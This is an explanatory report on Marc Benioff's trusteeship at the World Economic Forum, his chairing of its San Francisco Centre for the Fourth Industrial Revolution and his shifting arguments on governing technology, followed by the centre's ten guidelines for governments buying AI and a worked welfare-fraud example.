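# Marc Benioff, the World Economic Forum and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution

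## The Forum, its San Francisco centre and Benioff's role

Marc Benioff is the chair and chief executive of Salesforce, an American company he co-founded in 1999. It sells business software over the internet and now also sells AI agents, programs that carry out office work for its customers. Since 2016 he has been a trustee of the World Economic Forum (the Forum), the Swiss foundation that holds the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. In March 2017 the Forum opened a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in San Francisco, and Benioff became its first chair. The centre was meant to bring companies, governments, academics and civil society groups together to write rules for new technologies, including AI. Rule-making by companies and governments together is called public-private governance, and a process that includes all four groups is called "multistakeholder".

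### The Forum and its trustees

Klaus Schwab, a German engineer who taught business in Geneva, founded the Forum in 1971. Most of its money comes from about 1,000 member companies, typically with a turnover of more than five billion dollars. In 2011 the yearly fee ranged from $52,000 for an individual member to $527,000 for a "strategic partner", and companies that pay more take a larger part in the Forum's meetings and projects. Lashinsky (2016), in *Welcome to the Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, described the Forum as bringing academics, officials and technologists together with the business leaders "who pay for its activities". When such a body writes rules, some of the companies that fund it also make the products the rules cover.

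The Swiss government recognised the Forum in January 2015 as the "International Organization for Public-Private Cooperation". The Forum still cannot pass laws, fine companies or oblige governments to adopt anything it publishes. It produces soft law, which consists of guidelines, codes and standards that influence conduct but that no court enforces.

The Forum's Board of Trustees helps to set its strategy and, in Schwab's words, acts as a guardian of its "independence and impartiality" (World Economic Forum, 2016). A Managing Board does the executive work and reports to the trustees, according to the World Economic Forum's *Our leadership and governance*. Trustees come from business, politics, academia and civil society, and may not represent any personal or professional interest in the board's work, according to the Japanese edition of the World Economic Forum's *Leadership and governance*.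 In January 2016 they included the chairs of Nestlé, PepsiCo, Alibaba and Reliance Industries and the heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the Red Cross. The rule was demanding for this group because most of them ran organisations with a direct stake in the subjects the Forum takes up.

### The Fourth Industrial Revolution

The centre takes its name from Schwab's term for a present wave of change in which physical, digital and biological technologies merge. The number four depends on a particular way of counting, which Baker, in *World Economic Forum Opening S.F. Center to Study Disruptive Technology*, took from an article on the Forum's website:

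| Revolution | Start | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1780s | Steam power and mechanical production |
| Second | About 90 years later | Electricity and mass production |
| Third | 1969 | Information technology and automated production |
| Fourth | The present | Combinations of physical systems and machine intelligence |

Self-driving cars are part of the Fourth Industrial Revolution because they combine a machine with software that steers it. Gene editing and medicines designed for a single patient are also part of it.

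Schwab regards the fourth industrial revolution as building on the third, digital one, but he counts it separately because of the extent of the change. *Why the World Economic Forum launched a 'do tank'* (Cheney, 2017) quotes him on the transformation of "entire systems of production, management, and governance". He expected it to raise incomes but also feared it would increase inequality, mainly through the loss of jobs. The case for the centre can rest on a narrower claim, that technology is now changing faster than the rules for it, whether or not this is a separate revolution. Murat Sönmez, the centre's first head, argued for it on that ground. He told Reuters, in *World Economic Forum Launches San Francisco Tech Policy Center* (2016), that many policies date from before the internet and that policy-makers "don't know what to do".

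### From announcement to opening

The Forum presented the centre on 10 October 2016 to about 200 people in the Presidio, a former army base beside the Golden Gate Bridge. It called the event an opening, although Baker reported that it was still negotiating a lease. Benioff sat on the panel with Penny Pritzker, then US Secretary of Commerce, and executives of the health company Kaiser Permanente and the oil company Chevron. He asked whether the new revolution would be "for everyone or just for the 1 percent". Pritzker called it naive to think that technology could solve the world's problems without government, and pointed to the five million American truck drivers whose jobs self-driving vehicles might threaten.

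The centre opened on Friday 24 March 2017 at 1201 Ralston Avenue in the Presidio, the address given in the San Francisco Mayor's Office's *Mayor Lee to deliver remarks at the inaugural meeting* (2017). More than 120 people attended, including the mayors of San Francisco and Oakland, the governor of Washington State and the chancellor of the University of California at Berkeley.

Sönmez had joined the Forum in 2014 as its chief business officer, after a career in selling software. At the Silicon Valley company TIBCO, he had been head of global sales, chief marketing officer and finally the executive in charge of sales, delivery and field operations worldwide (World Economic Forum, 2014). He planned for the centre to have a staff of 50 to 60, working on about ten projects, by the end of 2017. The Forum would employ half the staff. The other half would be mostly fellows, people whom a company,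 university or government lends to the centre for a project.

The Forum's first list of subjects for the centre, in its *New Forum Center to Advance Global Cooperation on Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016), included AI and robotics, precision medicine, blockchain, civilian drones, autonomous vehicles, 3D printing and the health of the oceans. By the time the centre opened, according to Finance Americas' *World Economic Forum Launches Center in San Francisco*, the subjects were the jobs of the future, the ethics of AI, the industrial internet of things (factory equipment that exchanges data over a network), data flows across borders, civil drones, autonomous vehicles and the environmental commons.

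Sönmez liked to call the centre a "do tank" rather than a think tank. Lashinsky noted that action was a large ambition for an organisation "better known for its talking". To fit Sönmez's description, the centre has to show that somebody outside it did something differently.

### How a project runs

The Forum has described the centre's method only in outline, but the outline is consistent:

1. The centre takes up a question that a new technology has raised and that existing rules do not answer.
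2. Companies, governments and universities lend fellows to work on it. A fellow whom the employer goes on paying is also called a secondee.
3. The fellows, the centre's staff and outside participants, regulators among them, draft a framework: a set of principles or guidelines for whoever must decide about the technology.
4. A government tries the draft out on real work, in what the centre calls a pilot.
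5. The Forum publishes the result for others to copy. In its own description of the centre, *Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2017), it wanted frameworks that people could apply "across industries and national borders".

Workplace Insight (2018) summarises this as "co-design and pilot". The pilot separates the method from ordinary policy writing, because officials find out whether a guideline works before anyone recommends it widely. The centre needs a willing government to run a pilot, and without one the draft remains a publication. A weakness of the second step is that fellows bring their company's interests along with their knowledge of how it actually builds or buys a technology. It is unclear from the outline how the centre chose its questions or who had the final say on a draft. The steps are easiest to trace in the centre's project on guidelines for governments that buy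 AI.

A later project in Serbia shows how much a government adds. The Serbian government's office for information technology hosts the Forum's affiliated centre there. Until recently, a Serbian employee on long sick leave had to carry papers between the doctor, the employer and the state health insurance fund. The centre coordinated a new law, its bylaws and a digital system in parallel. More than 500 people took part in its public discussions of the law, and it then held information days for some 3,000 more before use of the system became compulsory. The World Economic Forum's *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Network 2024–2025 Impact Report* (2026) estimates that employers save between $7.5 million and $18 million a year in administration, based on the centres' own reporting. The law itself is not in doubt, and it exists because the centre's host was part of a state that could pass one,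 whereas the San Francisco centre had no such host.

### Benioff's offices

Benioff's formal tie to the Forum predates the centre. The trustees elected him to their board on 22 January 2016, nine months before the event in the Presidio. They elected Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, on the same day. Benioff did not join either of the board's two smaller bodies, the Governance Board and the Audit and Risk Committee, at that time.

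Benioff's role as chair is less clear. When the Forum announced the centre in October 2016, it introduced him as the chief executive of Salesforce and a trustee, and named Sönmez as the person who would lead the centre. In its biography of Benioff, *Marc Benioff*, the Forum writes that he "serves as the inaugural Chair" of the centre, but does not give a starting date or explain what the chair could decide. Sönmez ran the centre and sat on the Managing Board, so he reported to that board, which reported to the trustees. Judging by how the Forum divided the posts, Benioff most likely lent the centre his name and contacts and spoke for it in public, with no executive authority over its projects, though a charter of the centre could show otherwise.

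There is also no documented gift of money to the centre from Benioff or Salesforce. Neither the Forum's announcement nor its biography of Benioff mentions one, and neither do the launch reports by Reuters, Lashinsky and Baker. The omission from the biography is more significant because the biography describes his philanthropy in detail, including his rank among American donors and the two environmental initiatives he co-founded with the Forum. A large gift to the centre would have fitted there. Still, an omission is weak evidence, and a private donation remains possible.

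Benioff's documented role consists of a seat on the board that oversees the Forum, the title of first chair of the San Francisco centre, and public advocacy. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Marc R. Benioff* describes him as having embraced Schwab's idea that a company serves its employees, customers and community as well as its shareholders. In his own essays and speeches, he argued for joint governance of technology. Salesforce also seconded staff to one of the centre's projects on ethics.

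### The centre and the Forum in 2026

By January 2018 the Forum was working with host governments and private companies to plan affiliated centres outside San Francisco. The first to join the network, in the United Arab Emirates, says it launched in 2019. In June 2026 the Forum counted 24 centres in 18 countries. Five had started that January: one in London at Imperial College, one in Paris under the technology fair VivaTech, two in Abu Dhabi and one in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Ministries and state agencies host many of the others. The Forum calls all the centres independent and offers them expert contacts, guidance and a shared brand. Salesforce is among the partners of the centre in Medellín, Colombia.

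None of the 24 is in the United States. The San Francisco centre's old web address now leads to the World Economic Forum's *Centre for Frontier Technologies and Innovation*, whose four initiatives cover robotics, biotechnology, space and quantum technology. The Forum was using this name by October 2026, when it published *Why cybersecurity and physical autonomous AI must be governed together* (2026) under it. AI has moved to a separate Centre for AI Excellence. The San Francisco office stayed open after the name changed. The World Economic Forum's *ECP Spring 2026*, a job advertisement, described the office as home to staff from several of the Forum's centres, including the AI centre, and as a place for summits, delegations and round tables of chief executives.

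The stated purpose has also changed. In 2016 the Forum wanted "policy frameworks and norms to govern" new technologies. In the 2026 descriptions, the renamed centre concentrates on speeding up their adoption "in a safe and equitable manner", and the new centres in London and Paris also put AI adoption first in their missions. But Rwanda's centre, for one, still designs and tests governance frameworks.

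Benioff's title has therefore outlasted what it referred to. His biography, which mentions awards from 2024, still describes him as chair. Perhaps nobody succeeded him, or nobody has updated the line.

His seat on the board is better documented. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026), published on 1 September 2026, lists him as a trustee. He has kept the seat through several changes of leadership. Schwab gave up the chair and left the board in April 2025. Peter Brabeck-Letmathe, a former head of Nestlé, replaced him but resigned that August. Larry Fink of the investment company BlackRock and André Hoffmann of the drug maker Roche then became interim co-chairs, and Alois Zwinggi became president in 2026. Bilanz's *Wie gehts weiter an der WEF-Spitze?* (2026) reports that the leadership proposed in June 2026 to shrink the 28-member board and concentrate power in fewer hands,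 and that the trustees refused. Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026) reports that the trustees voted unanimously on 4 December to offer the chair to Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, from the second half of March 2027. She was already a trustee when Benioff joined the board.

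## Benioff's argument for governing technology jointly

Benioff argued for joint governance in short pieces: a letter in February 2016, remarks at Davos in 2016 and 2017, an essay in the magazine *Fortune*, and a foreword to the 2017 American edition of Schwab's book. The letter is the most direct. In *Why businesses are the greatest platforms for change* (2016), he wrote that society was entering "uncharted territory" and that governments, business leaders, scientists and citizens needed to work together to steer the new technologies. He did not number his reasons, but his texts and speeches of those two years contain a fairly complete argument:

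1. Technology is changing faster, and in more areas of life, than in earlier industrial revolutions.
2. Most technology is neither good nor bad in itself, so the outcome depends on the people who use it.
3. Governments and their rules have not kept up.
4. Companies know the technology and have the reach to steer it.
5. Companies and governments should therefore work out the rules together, with scientists and citizens.

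The fifth step doesn't follow from the first four, even if they are true. Companies that know a technology well could advise a government, which would then write the rules alone. Benioff also has to show that companies should write them with the government, even though the rules would cover their own products.

### A faster revolution

Benioff took the first step of his argument from Schwab. In the foreword, he accepts that three earlier revolutions also changed society, and singles out the speed at which ideas and technologies now spread. In *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Schwab (2016) counts a fourth because the pace of change is exponential, many technologies are combining, and whole systems are changing at once. He writes that the spindle took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe, while the internet spread around the world in less than ten. He also compares Detroit's three largest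 companies in 1990 with Silicon Valley's three largest in 2014. Their revenues were about the same ($250 billion and $247 billion), but the Detroit companies employed 1.2 million people and the Silicon Valley companies 137,000.

The figures are better evidence of speed than of a fourth revolution. Schwab assigns computers and the internet to the third, and the Silicon Valley companies of 2014 made their money from both. The American writer Jeremy Rifkin raised a similar objection to Schwab in 2016, which Moll (2022) recounts in an article also called *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*. Rifkin argued that digital technology has always worked by turning sounds, images and even biological systems into information and linking them in networks, and that its falling cost had been speeding up change for some 35 years.

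Ian Moll, an education scholar in Johannesburg, rejects the concept of a fourth industrial revolution altogether. In *The Myth of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2021), he derived five tests from the history of the first. A real industrial revolution must bring a technological revolution, a new way of working, new relations at the workplace, new forms of community, and a transformation of the world's economy and society. He finds all five in the second and third revolutions but not in the present. In *Why there is no technological revolution, let alone a 'Fourth Industrial Revolution'* (2023), he applies only the technological test and traces each supposedly new technology to an older one. He traces machine learning to a draughts program of the 1950s, industrial robots to a machine that began operating in a Connecticut foundry in 1961, and the internet of things to the internet of 1969.

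Moll makes too much of these technologies' long histories. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for decades before the first industrial revolution, so a technology can have an old ancestor and still cause a revolution later. He also finished revising the article in April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and his conclusion that there was no AI revolution looks mistaken now. He and Rifkin have a stronger case for doubting that the present should be counted as a separate industrial revolution.

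Benioff's argument and the case for the centre both depend only on the claim that technology is advancing faster than the rules. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, supported that claim in July 2026 when he said that AI capabilities were outpacing "both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to Common Dreams.

Benioff had a commercial reason to stress the size of the change. On one web page, Salesforce told visitors that the Fourth Industrial Revolution was "driving massive global change", offered to help them keep up, and sent them to Trailhead, its training site. Salesforce also made the phrase the theme of Dreamforce, its annual customer conference, in 2017. According to GZ Consulting's *Dreamforce Keynote* (2017), 170,000 people registered. Benioff listed self-driving vehicles, AI and nanotechnology on stage,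 and the company presented new products, including a version of Trailhead that he proposed as one answer to the skills shortage. Moll describes a formula for such talks, which opens with a list of technologies that "make us feel outdated". Benioff's sales interest is a reason to check the evidence he gave for his claim, though it does not make the claim false.

### Jobs and "digital refugees"

Most of that evidence concerned work. At Davos in January 2017, Benioff predicted that AI would create "digital refugees", tens of millions of people displaced from their jobs. In the *Fortune* essay of the same day, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff: How Business Leaders Can Help Narrow Income Inequality* (2017), he wrote that automation would put at risk 57% of jobs in the OECD (a group of 35 mostly rich countries), 47% in the United States and 77% in China. He attributed all three figures to the World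 Bank.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, not the World Bank, first published the American figure, in 2013. They estimated the share of Americans working in occupations that computers could technically take over, perhaps within a decade or two, and did not predict how many would lose their jobs. In 2016 economists writing for the OECD looked at the tasks within each job instead of at whole occupations, and put the share at high risk at 9% across 21 countries. Their figure is much lower because many jobs in threatened occupations include tasks that were hard to automate, such as dealing with people. Benioff's 47% was defensible in 2017 as an estimate of what was technically possible. But he also wrote that AI and robotics "are rapidly consuming jobs", which such an estimate does not show.

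His remedies fit less easily with his conclusion. The essay proposes retraining displaced workers and, for those who cannot retrain, considering a universal basic income, a government payment on top of whatever people earn. Companies can pay for courses, as Benioff suggested at Davos, but a basic income requires a law and taxes, and companies have no special knowledge of how to design a tax. When the moderator asked him what to do about digital refugees, he said that only "multi-stakeholder dialogues" of corporate, government and social leaders would produce an answer, and he admitted that there was "no clear path forward", as GeekWire reported. So in early 2017 he was recommending a process for finding rules but had few specific rules to propose.

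### Neutral tools and harmful products

According to GZ Consulting, Benioff said at Dreamforce in 2017 that most technology is neutral in its effect on society, and concluded that developers and companies have a duty to use it responsibly. His *Fortune* essay is built around four values (trust, growth, innovation and equality). Under "trust", it gives the example of a private security company's armed drone that patrols a neighbourhood in place of two police officers and helps to make an arrest when it finds something out of order. Benioff asks whether people will trust such machines, and wants transparency and protection against hacking and oppression. The example fits badly with his view that most technology is neutral, because somebody has to decide to arm the drone, and a government has to let a private company do police work, before anyone can use it well or badly.

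If the technology is coming anyway, the people governing it jointly can decide how the drone behaves but not whether it should fly. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution Will Not Bring the Future We Want* criticizes the whole concept of a fourth industrial revolution on this ground, arguing that portraying technologies as inevitable "only serves to close off critique". Schwab's book supports both readings, since he calls momentous change inevitable but also denies that technology is a force "over which we have no control".

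Benioff soon gave up neutrality on social media. At Davos in January 2018 he compared it to cigarettes, which harm people who use them as intended. He blamed product designers for making technology more addictive and said that government was "going to have to be involved" (Bach, 2018, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Wants to Regulate Facebook Like Cigarettes*). He added that chief executives were not doing enough and politicians had to step in (CBS News, *Salesforce CEO Benioff Compares Facebook To 'Big Tobacco'*). He was calling for ordinary regulation, in which the state sets limits and companies obey them. This was an easy position for him to take, because Salesforce sold software to businesses and the limits would have fallen mainly on Facebook and similar companies.

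### Slow governments and capable companies

Benioff took the third and fourth steps of his argument at Davos on 23 January 2016, the day after the trustees elected him to their board. The World Economic Forum's *Redefine the Future by Using Technology to Create Opportunities and Bridge Gaps* (2016) reports that he spoke of a "leadership crisis" and said every country needed a "minister of the future" to look ahead and plan. It also reports that he said the head of a country could no longer define leadership, and that he called for multistakeholder dialogues. These are different remedies, because a minister of the future would make the state itself more capable, and a more capable state has less need of companies to help write its rules. Kazakhstan now has a minister of artificial intelligence, a post close to the one Benioff proposed.

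Two other speakers on the panel showed how far apart the parties to such a dialogue can be. Maurice Lévy, head of the advertising group Publicis, said that chief executives could not wait for politicians and had to "insist that they make the right decisions". Sharan Burrow, who led the International Trade Union Confederation, said greed was "outstripping opportunity" and doubted that current business models and approaches to public or private governance could deliver what was needed.

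Benioff's main example of what companies can do, in the 2016 letter, is Henri Dunant, a Swiss businessman. After the Battle of Solferino in 1859, Dunant organised local people to care for the wounded, and he later helped to found the Red Cross. Benioff admires him for applying business skills to humanitarian work. The example supports the claim about reach, but Dunant was not drafting rules for his own trade, and armies had a legal duty to protect the wounded only after governments signed the first Geneva Convention in 1864. Benioff's other examples are mostly charity. The letter lists more than $100 million in Salesforce grants and 1.1 million hours of volunteering, and Benioff elsewhere describes $22.5 million for schools in San Francisco and Oakland. These examples show that a company can do good outside its business, but not that it can help to regulate that business fairly.

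### Who gains from a shared table

Critics of the Forum argue that because member companies finance it, joint rule-making there gives a strong voice to companies with money at stake and a weak one to people who cannot afford membership. This can matter even when everyone acts in good faith, since a company's expert may sincerely prefer the definition that leaves the company's product out. Moll sees the Fourth Industrial Revolution as an ideology that serves economic elites, and quotes the South African policy researcher Alison Gillwald, who called it one of the most successful "lobbying and policy influence instruments of our time".

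Schwab argues that the revolution affects every country and sector, so shaping it is not a task for "any single stakeholder", and that cooperation lets people from all parts of the world take part. In his endorsement of Schwab's 2017 edition, Benioff adds that the "stakeholder principle" should make the benefits as much a public good as a private gain. This is a fair case for listening to companies, but it does not address the advantage they gain by paying for the meeting. The Forum's rule on trustees' interests does not address it either, and applies only to the board, not to the fellows who draft a project's guidelines.

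The objection is weaker where a government must approve the result, since officials can reject a draft that suits only the people who wrote it. It is strongest where companies both write a guideline and decide whether to follow it.

### From the "Fifth Industrial Revolution" to Section 230

In January 2020 Benioff told Schwab on stage at Davos that the coming decade would bring a "Fifth Industrial Revolution" about saving the planet. Schwab had presented the fourth only four years earlier, and such a short interval is consistent with the view of scholars who regard the numbering as rhetoric. For this fifth revolution, according to Salesforce, Benioff wanted companies to appoint an officer for ethical and humane use, a post Salesforce already had, which again placed the duty inside the company.

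By January 2026 Benioff was calling for AI to be regulated by law. "There has to be some regulation," he told CNBC, as quoted in Tech.co's *Salesforce CEO: There Has to Be Some AI Regulation*. At Davos that month he spoke of AI models that had coached children towards suicide, and criticised Section 230, the 1996 US law that makes users, not the websites that host them, responsible for what they post. According to Quartz, he said technology companies hate every regulation except Section 230, which frees them from responsibility. Angelo (2026), in *Billionaire Marc Benioff challenges the AI sector*, dates his criticism of the law to 2019.

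Benioff spoke as if Section 230 plainly protects a chatbot's maker. Angelo writes only that it could, and the doubt is reasonable, because a chatbot's words come from the company's own model, not from an outside user. Either way, Benioff clearly wanted companies to answer to someone outside. On the same panel, Ruth Porat, president of Google's parent company Alphabet, put more weight on safeguards inside companies, according to Digital Watch's *Where Can New Growth Come From?* (2026).

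### The commission on AI for Good

Six months later, on 2 July 2026, Benioff returned to joint governance when he, President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Doreen Bogdan-Martin announced the AI for Good Global Commission. Benioff and Kagame are co-chairs. Bogdan-Martin heads the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, which provides the secretariat. Benioff told Axios, in *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), that the commission would unite "the people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy, and represent communities", nearly the same groups he had listed in his 2016 letter.

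Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission to expand access* (2026) names 44 founding members. By employer or office, they divide as follows:

| Background | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and investment firms | 27 | Salesforce, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Pfizer |
| National governments | 8 | Rwanda, Estonia, Iceland, Singapore, Nigeria |
| International organisations | 6 | ITU, UNESCO, World Trade Organization, African Union |
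| Others | 3 | GSMA (the mobile operators' association), Human Technology Foundation |

Companies hold more than three times as many seats as governments. Nobody on the list represents a trade union or a university, so the members who "represent communities" must be mainly the politicians and the two or three people from foundations. André Hoffmann, the Forum's interim co-chair, is also a member.

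The imbalance is less alarming because the commission does not write binding rules. ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* says the commission's purpose is to help "identify practical pathways" to trust, responsible innovation and human capability. Its subjects include the limits of large language models, shortages of infrastructure and of data in many languages, the concentration of computing power in few hands, and the effect of AI on young people's judgement. Members are also to draw on lessons from the regulation of social media, where Benioff had asked for government action in 2018. Governments have a separate forum, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in the same week and gave every country a voice.

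Axios doubted that the commission could agree on concrete goals while governments differ so widely on regulation, and thought its best chance was internet access for the 2.2 billion people who lack it. The first meeting did little to settle that doubt. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) describes the result as a call for "urgent action on trust, equitable access, and real-world AI solutions", with no commitment by any member. The commission is new and may still produce more.

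### Product liability

At Dreamforce in September 2026, Benioff moved towards leaving governance to companies. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia and a member of the commission, had just told the audience that AI needed no new laws. Asked for his view, Benioff spoke of a "very fluid moment" and said "we already have regulations around the models", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce* (2026).

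Herrera (2026), in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*, reports that, in an interview with *Fortune*, Benioff put responsibility largely on the companies that make AI and declined to say whether governments should regulate them. He said companies should look ahead to prevent harm and rank their values, so they know which comes first when two conflict. He also proposed a public ranking of companies by their ethics. For enforcement, he pointed to product liability, the law under which a car maker pays when a faulty vehicle injures someone.

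Salesforce had interests on both sides of this question. It invests in some AI companies, and Albertson (2026) reported in *AI progress and responsibility* that on the first day of the conference, the company announced a closer product tie with Anthropic and its own model built on Nvidia's technology. Regulation of AI models would now affect Salesforce's partners and products much more than rules for Facebook would have in 2018. That may explain Benioff's caution, though he had the same kind of interests in January, when he called for regulation.

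Product liability fits his attack on Section 230. In both cases he wants courts to be able to make companies pay for harm, and Congress would only have to remove an immunity. The weakness of this approach is that a liability suit normally begins with an injury, while Benioff told Herrera that companies must answer for their technology "before people are hurt". The prospect of damages can make a company careful beforehand if victims can prove what went wrong. But Benioff said that only the companies know what is going on in their labs. If so, victims will struggle to prove it unless a law forces the companies to open their records.

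Benioff's belief in what companies know has outlasted most of his original argument, but he now draws a different conclusion from it. In 2016 he used it to argue that companies should govern technology jointly with governments. In 2026 he gave it as a reason for companies to hold themselves responsible, although it is at least as good a reason for outside inspection. He still thinks technological change is unusually fast. He abandoned the claim that technology is neutral when he compared social media to tobacco, and his remark about existing regulations is hard to reconcile with the claim that rules lag behind technology, the centre's reason for existing. He still co-chairs a commission founded on joint governance, but he did not propose joint governance when *Fortune* asked him who should control AI.

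## The centre's AI projects and its guidelines for governments buying AI

While Benioff argued for joint governance in public, the centre's AI team in San Francisco was trying it out. Kay Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer, led the team. Besides the project on ethics inside technology companies, the Forum's main AI projects in these years were:

- Guidelines for governments that buy AI. The Forum announced them in September 2019 and reissued them as a toolkit in June 2020.
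- The Global AI Council, which the Forum launched in May 2019 as an advisory group. Its members, according to VentureBeat, included Microsoft's president Brad Smith, the investor Kai-Fu Lee and ministers from several countries.
- A project with New Zealand on how regulators should deal with AI. A New Zealand official worked on it as a fellow, and the Forum published the resulting paper in June 2020.
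- A toolkit for company boards, published in January 2020, with questions that directors can put to managers about AI.
- Two frameworks for facial recognition. The first, in 2020, covered the flow of passengers through places such as airports. The second, in 2021, covered police investigations, and Interpol and the Dutch police helped to write it.
- The AI Governance Alliance, a group of companies, governments and researchers that the Forum launched in June 2023, mainly to work on generative AI.

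The San Francisco team ran the first five, although it tested some of the drafts abroad. The Alliance grew out of a meeting in the Presidio in April 2023, but it became a programme of the whole Forum and is harder to assign to one office. The procurement guidelines spread most widely. By 2022 they were among the projects that the Forum's affiliated centres had copied most, according to the Forum's *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022).

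### Buying power in place of regulation

A government that wants AI systems to be explainable can pass a law, which takes years and a majority in parliament. It can also refuse to buy any system whose maker cannot explain it. Procurement can make soft law binding, because once an official copies a guideline into a contract, a court can enforce it against the supplier.

The World Economic Forum also hoped that *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020) would have an effect beyond individual contracts. It argued that government purchases often shape a market in its early years and could set a baseline while the industry was still debating its own standards. A company that has to document its model for one large public customer may find it cheaper to document it for everyone. The Forum cited cybersecurity and cloud computing as precedents, since governments had already set standards as buyers in both.

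Governments can't use their buying power to influence companies that never sell to them, or systems that officials build themselves. In-house systems are common. The World Economic Forum cites a study of American federal agencies in which in-house developers built just over half of the AI tools, and a Brazilian count in which they built at least 33 of 44. Using buying power this way is sound for a single contract, but the Forum concluded that "more evidence is needed" that public buying makes the wider AI market more ethical.

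### Who wrote the guidelines

The project began in November 2018. Forum staff worked on the draft for about ten months with fellows from the UK government's Office for AI, the consultancy Deloitte and Salesforce. Splunk, which sells software for searching and monitoring data, helped convene the workshops. More than 200 people from government, business, universities and civil society had taken part by the time the toolkit was finished, according to the Forum.

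Early workshops in San Francisco and London showed that public bodies often could not find or use their own data, officials lacked the knowledge to choose between AI products, and nobody was sure which ethical standards applied. Officials reacted by putting off purchases or by choosing large, well-known suppliers.

The 2020 toolkit has five lead authors: an official seconded from the Office for AI, the Forum's project lead, a student fellow from McGill University, a secondee from Deloitte Canada, and Splunk's director of government affairs for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Michael Costigan, Salesforce's fellow at the centre, and Kathy Baxter, who worked on ethical AI at the company, are among several dozen contributors.

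### The ten guidelines and the risk factors

The guidelines apply once a public body thinks that AI might solve its problem. They follow the order of a purchase only roughly:

| No. | Guideline | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describe the problem, not the solution | States the need and buys in stages, with trials |
| 2 | Define the public benefit and assess the risks | Carries out an impact assessment before inviting bids |
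| 3 | Follow the national AI strategy | Learns from other agencies' purchases |
| 4 | Include relevant laws and codes | Names the rules on data and rights in the invitation to bid |
| 5 | Check access to data | Settles which data exist, who answers for them and what bidders may see |
| 6 | State the limits of the data | Discloses gaps and bias, and asks bidders how they would handle them |
| 7 | Use a diverse, multidisciplinary team | Brings in data scientists, lawyers and people who know the service |
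| 8 | Insist on accountability and transparency | Asks for documentation and, where needed, independent audits |
| 9 | Keep the supplier engaged after the sale | Arranges testing, staff training and transfer of knowledge |
| 10 | Give suppliers a level playing field | Contacts many suppliers early and avoids dependence on one |

The first guideline differs most from ordinary purchasing, in which an official writes a detailed specification and compares prices. The Forum modelled it on the GovTech Catalyst, a British scheme in which a public body described a problem and companies proposed solutions. Five companies received up to £50,000 each to build a prototype in 12 weeks, and the best two then received up to £500,000 each to develop a product within a year.

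The buyer does not have to apply all ten guidelines with equal force. How strictly they apply depends on the risk, which the buyer judges by five groups of factors:

- Data: how sensitive and reliable they are, and whether people consented to this use of them.
- Field of use: whether it attracts close public scrutiny, as health, policing and immigration do.
- People affected: how many there are, how severely the system could affect them, and whether they are vulnerable.
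- Money: what a wrong decision could cost the agency or an individual, including lost access to credit or insurance.
- The agency's own work: how central the system is to it, how many jobs it replaces, and whether a person checks the results.

A spam filter scores low on nearly all of these factors, while a system that helps decide whether a child goes into care scores high. The Forum gave no formula for adding the factors up. It referred buyers to Canada's directive on automated decisions, which has four levels of impact, from brief and reversible to permanent.

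The procurement-law scholar Sanchez-Graells reviewed the 2019 version in *'Experimental' WEF/UK Guidelines for AI Procurement* and thought the advice on data was its best part. The rest, he wrote, worked "as an issue-spotting instrument rather than as a guidance tool". For example, the guidelines told officials to balance trade secrets against transparency, but legal scholars were still arguing over how to do that. He also saw no easy way to turn "public benefit" into a criterion for scoring bids, and advised other governments to wait before adopting the guidelines. In 2020 the Forum added a workbook of questions and checklists, which answers part of this criticism, but officials who don't know what a good answer looks like will still have difficulty.

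### A worked example: welfare fraud

Suppose a welfare department pays a million claims and suspects that 20,000 of them are fraudulent. Its investigators choose cases by hand and miss most of the fraud. The Forum lists fraud detection as a well-tested use of AI that becomes risky if the data are poor or the system singles out vulnerable groups.

Under the first guideline, the department would describe its problem rather than advertise for a machine-learning model. It might say that it needs to find more fraudulent claims without delaying payments to people entitled to them. Bidders could then offer something simpler, such as automatic comparison with payroll records, and under the second guideline the department should choose that if it works better.

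The department then assesses the project's risks, which the World Economic Forum's workbook reduces to eight yes-or-no questions. Several raise concerns, because the project is in an area of public interest, uses sensitive personal data, and needs a person to validate critical decisions about citizens. The department also has to check its records of past fraud. If investigators used to concentrate on certain districts, the records will contain more fraud from those districts whatever the true rate, and a model trained on them will keep directing investigators there. The department discloses this in the invitation to bid and asks bidders how they would correct for it.

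Suppose one bidder offers a system that catches 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It would flag 18,000 fraudulent claims and 49,000 honest ones (5% of 980,000). The system classifies about 95% of all claims correctly, yet 73% of the claims it flags are honest. A contract that let it stop payments automatically would hurt far more honest claimants than fraudsters, so the system should only flag cases for an officer to examine.

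A system can also be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them differently, which *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) explains with a case from criminal justice. Here, the system might make 50 mistakes per 1,000 claims in each of two districts, but wrongly flag honest people in one and miss frauds in the other. The department has to ask for the two kinds of error separately, which a purchasing officer without statistical training may not know to do.

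The contract then has to cover several years of use. Following the toolkit, the department would require:

1. a log of how the supplier built, trained and tested the model, open to independent auditors;
2. a way for claimants to challenge a decision;
3. regular testing against new claims, with a set point at which the supplier must retrain the model;
4. ownership of the system's output, or at least a share in it, and deletion of the department's data when the contract ends;
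5. training for staff, and open standards and licences that let another company take over.

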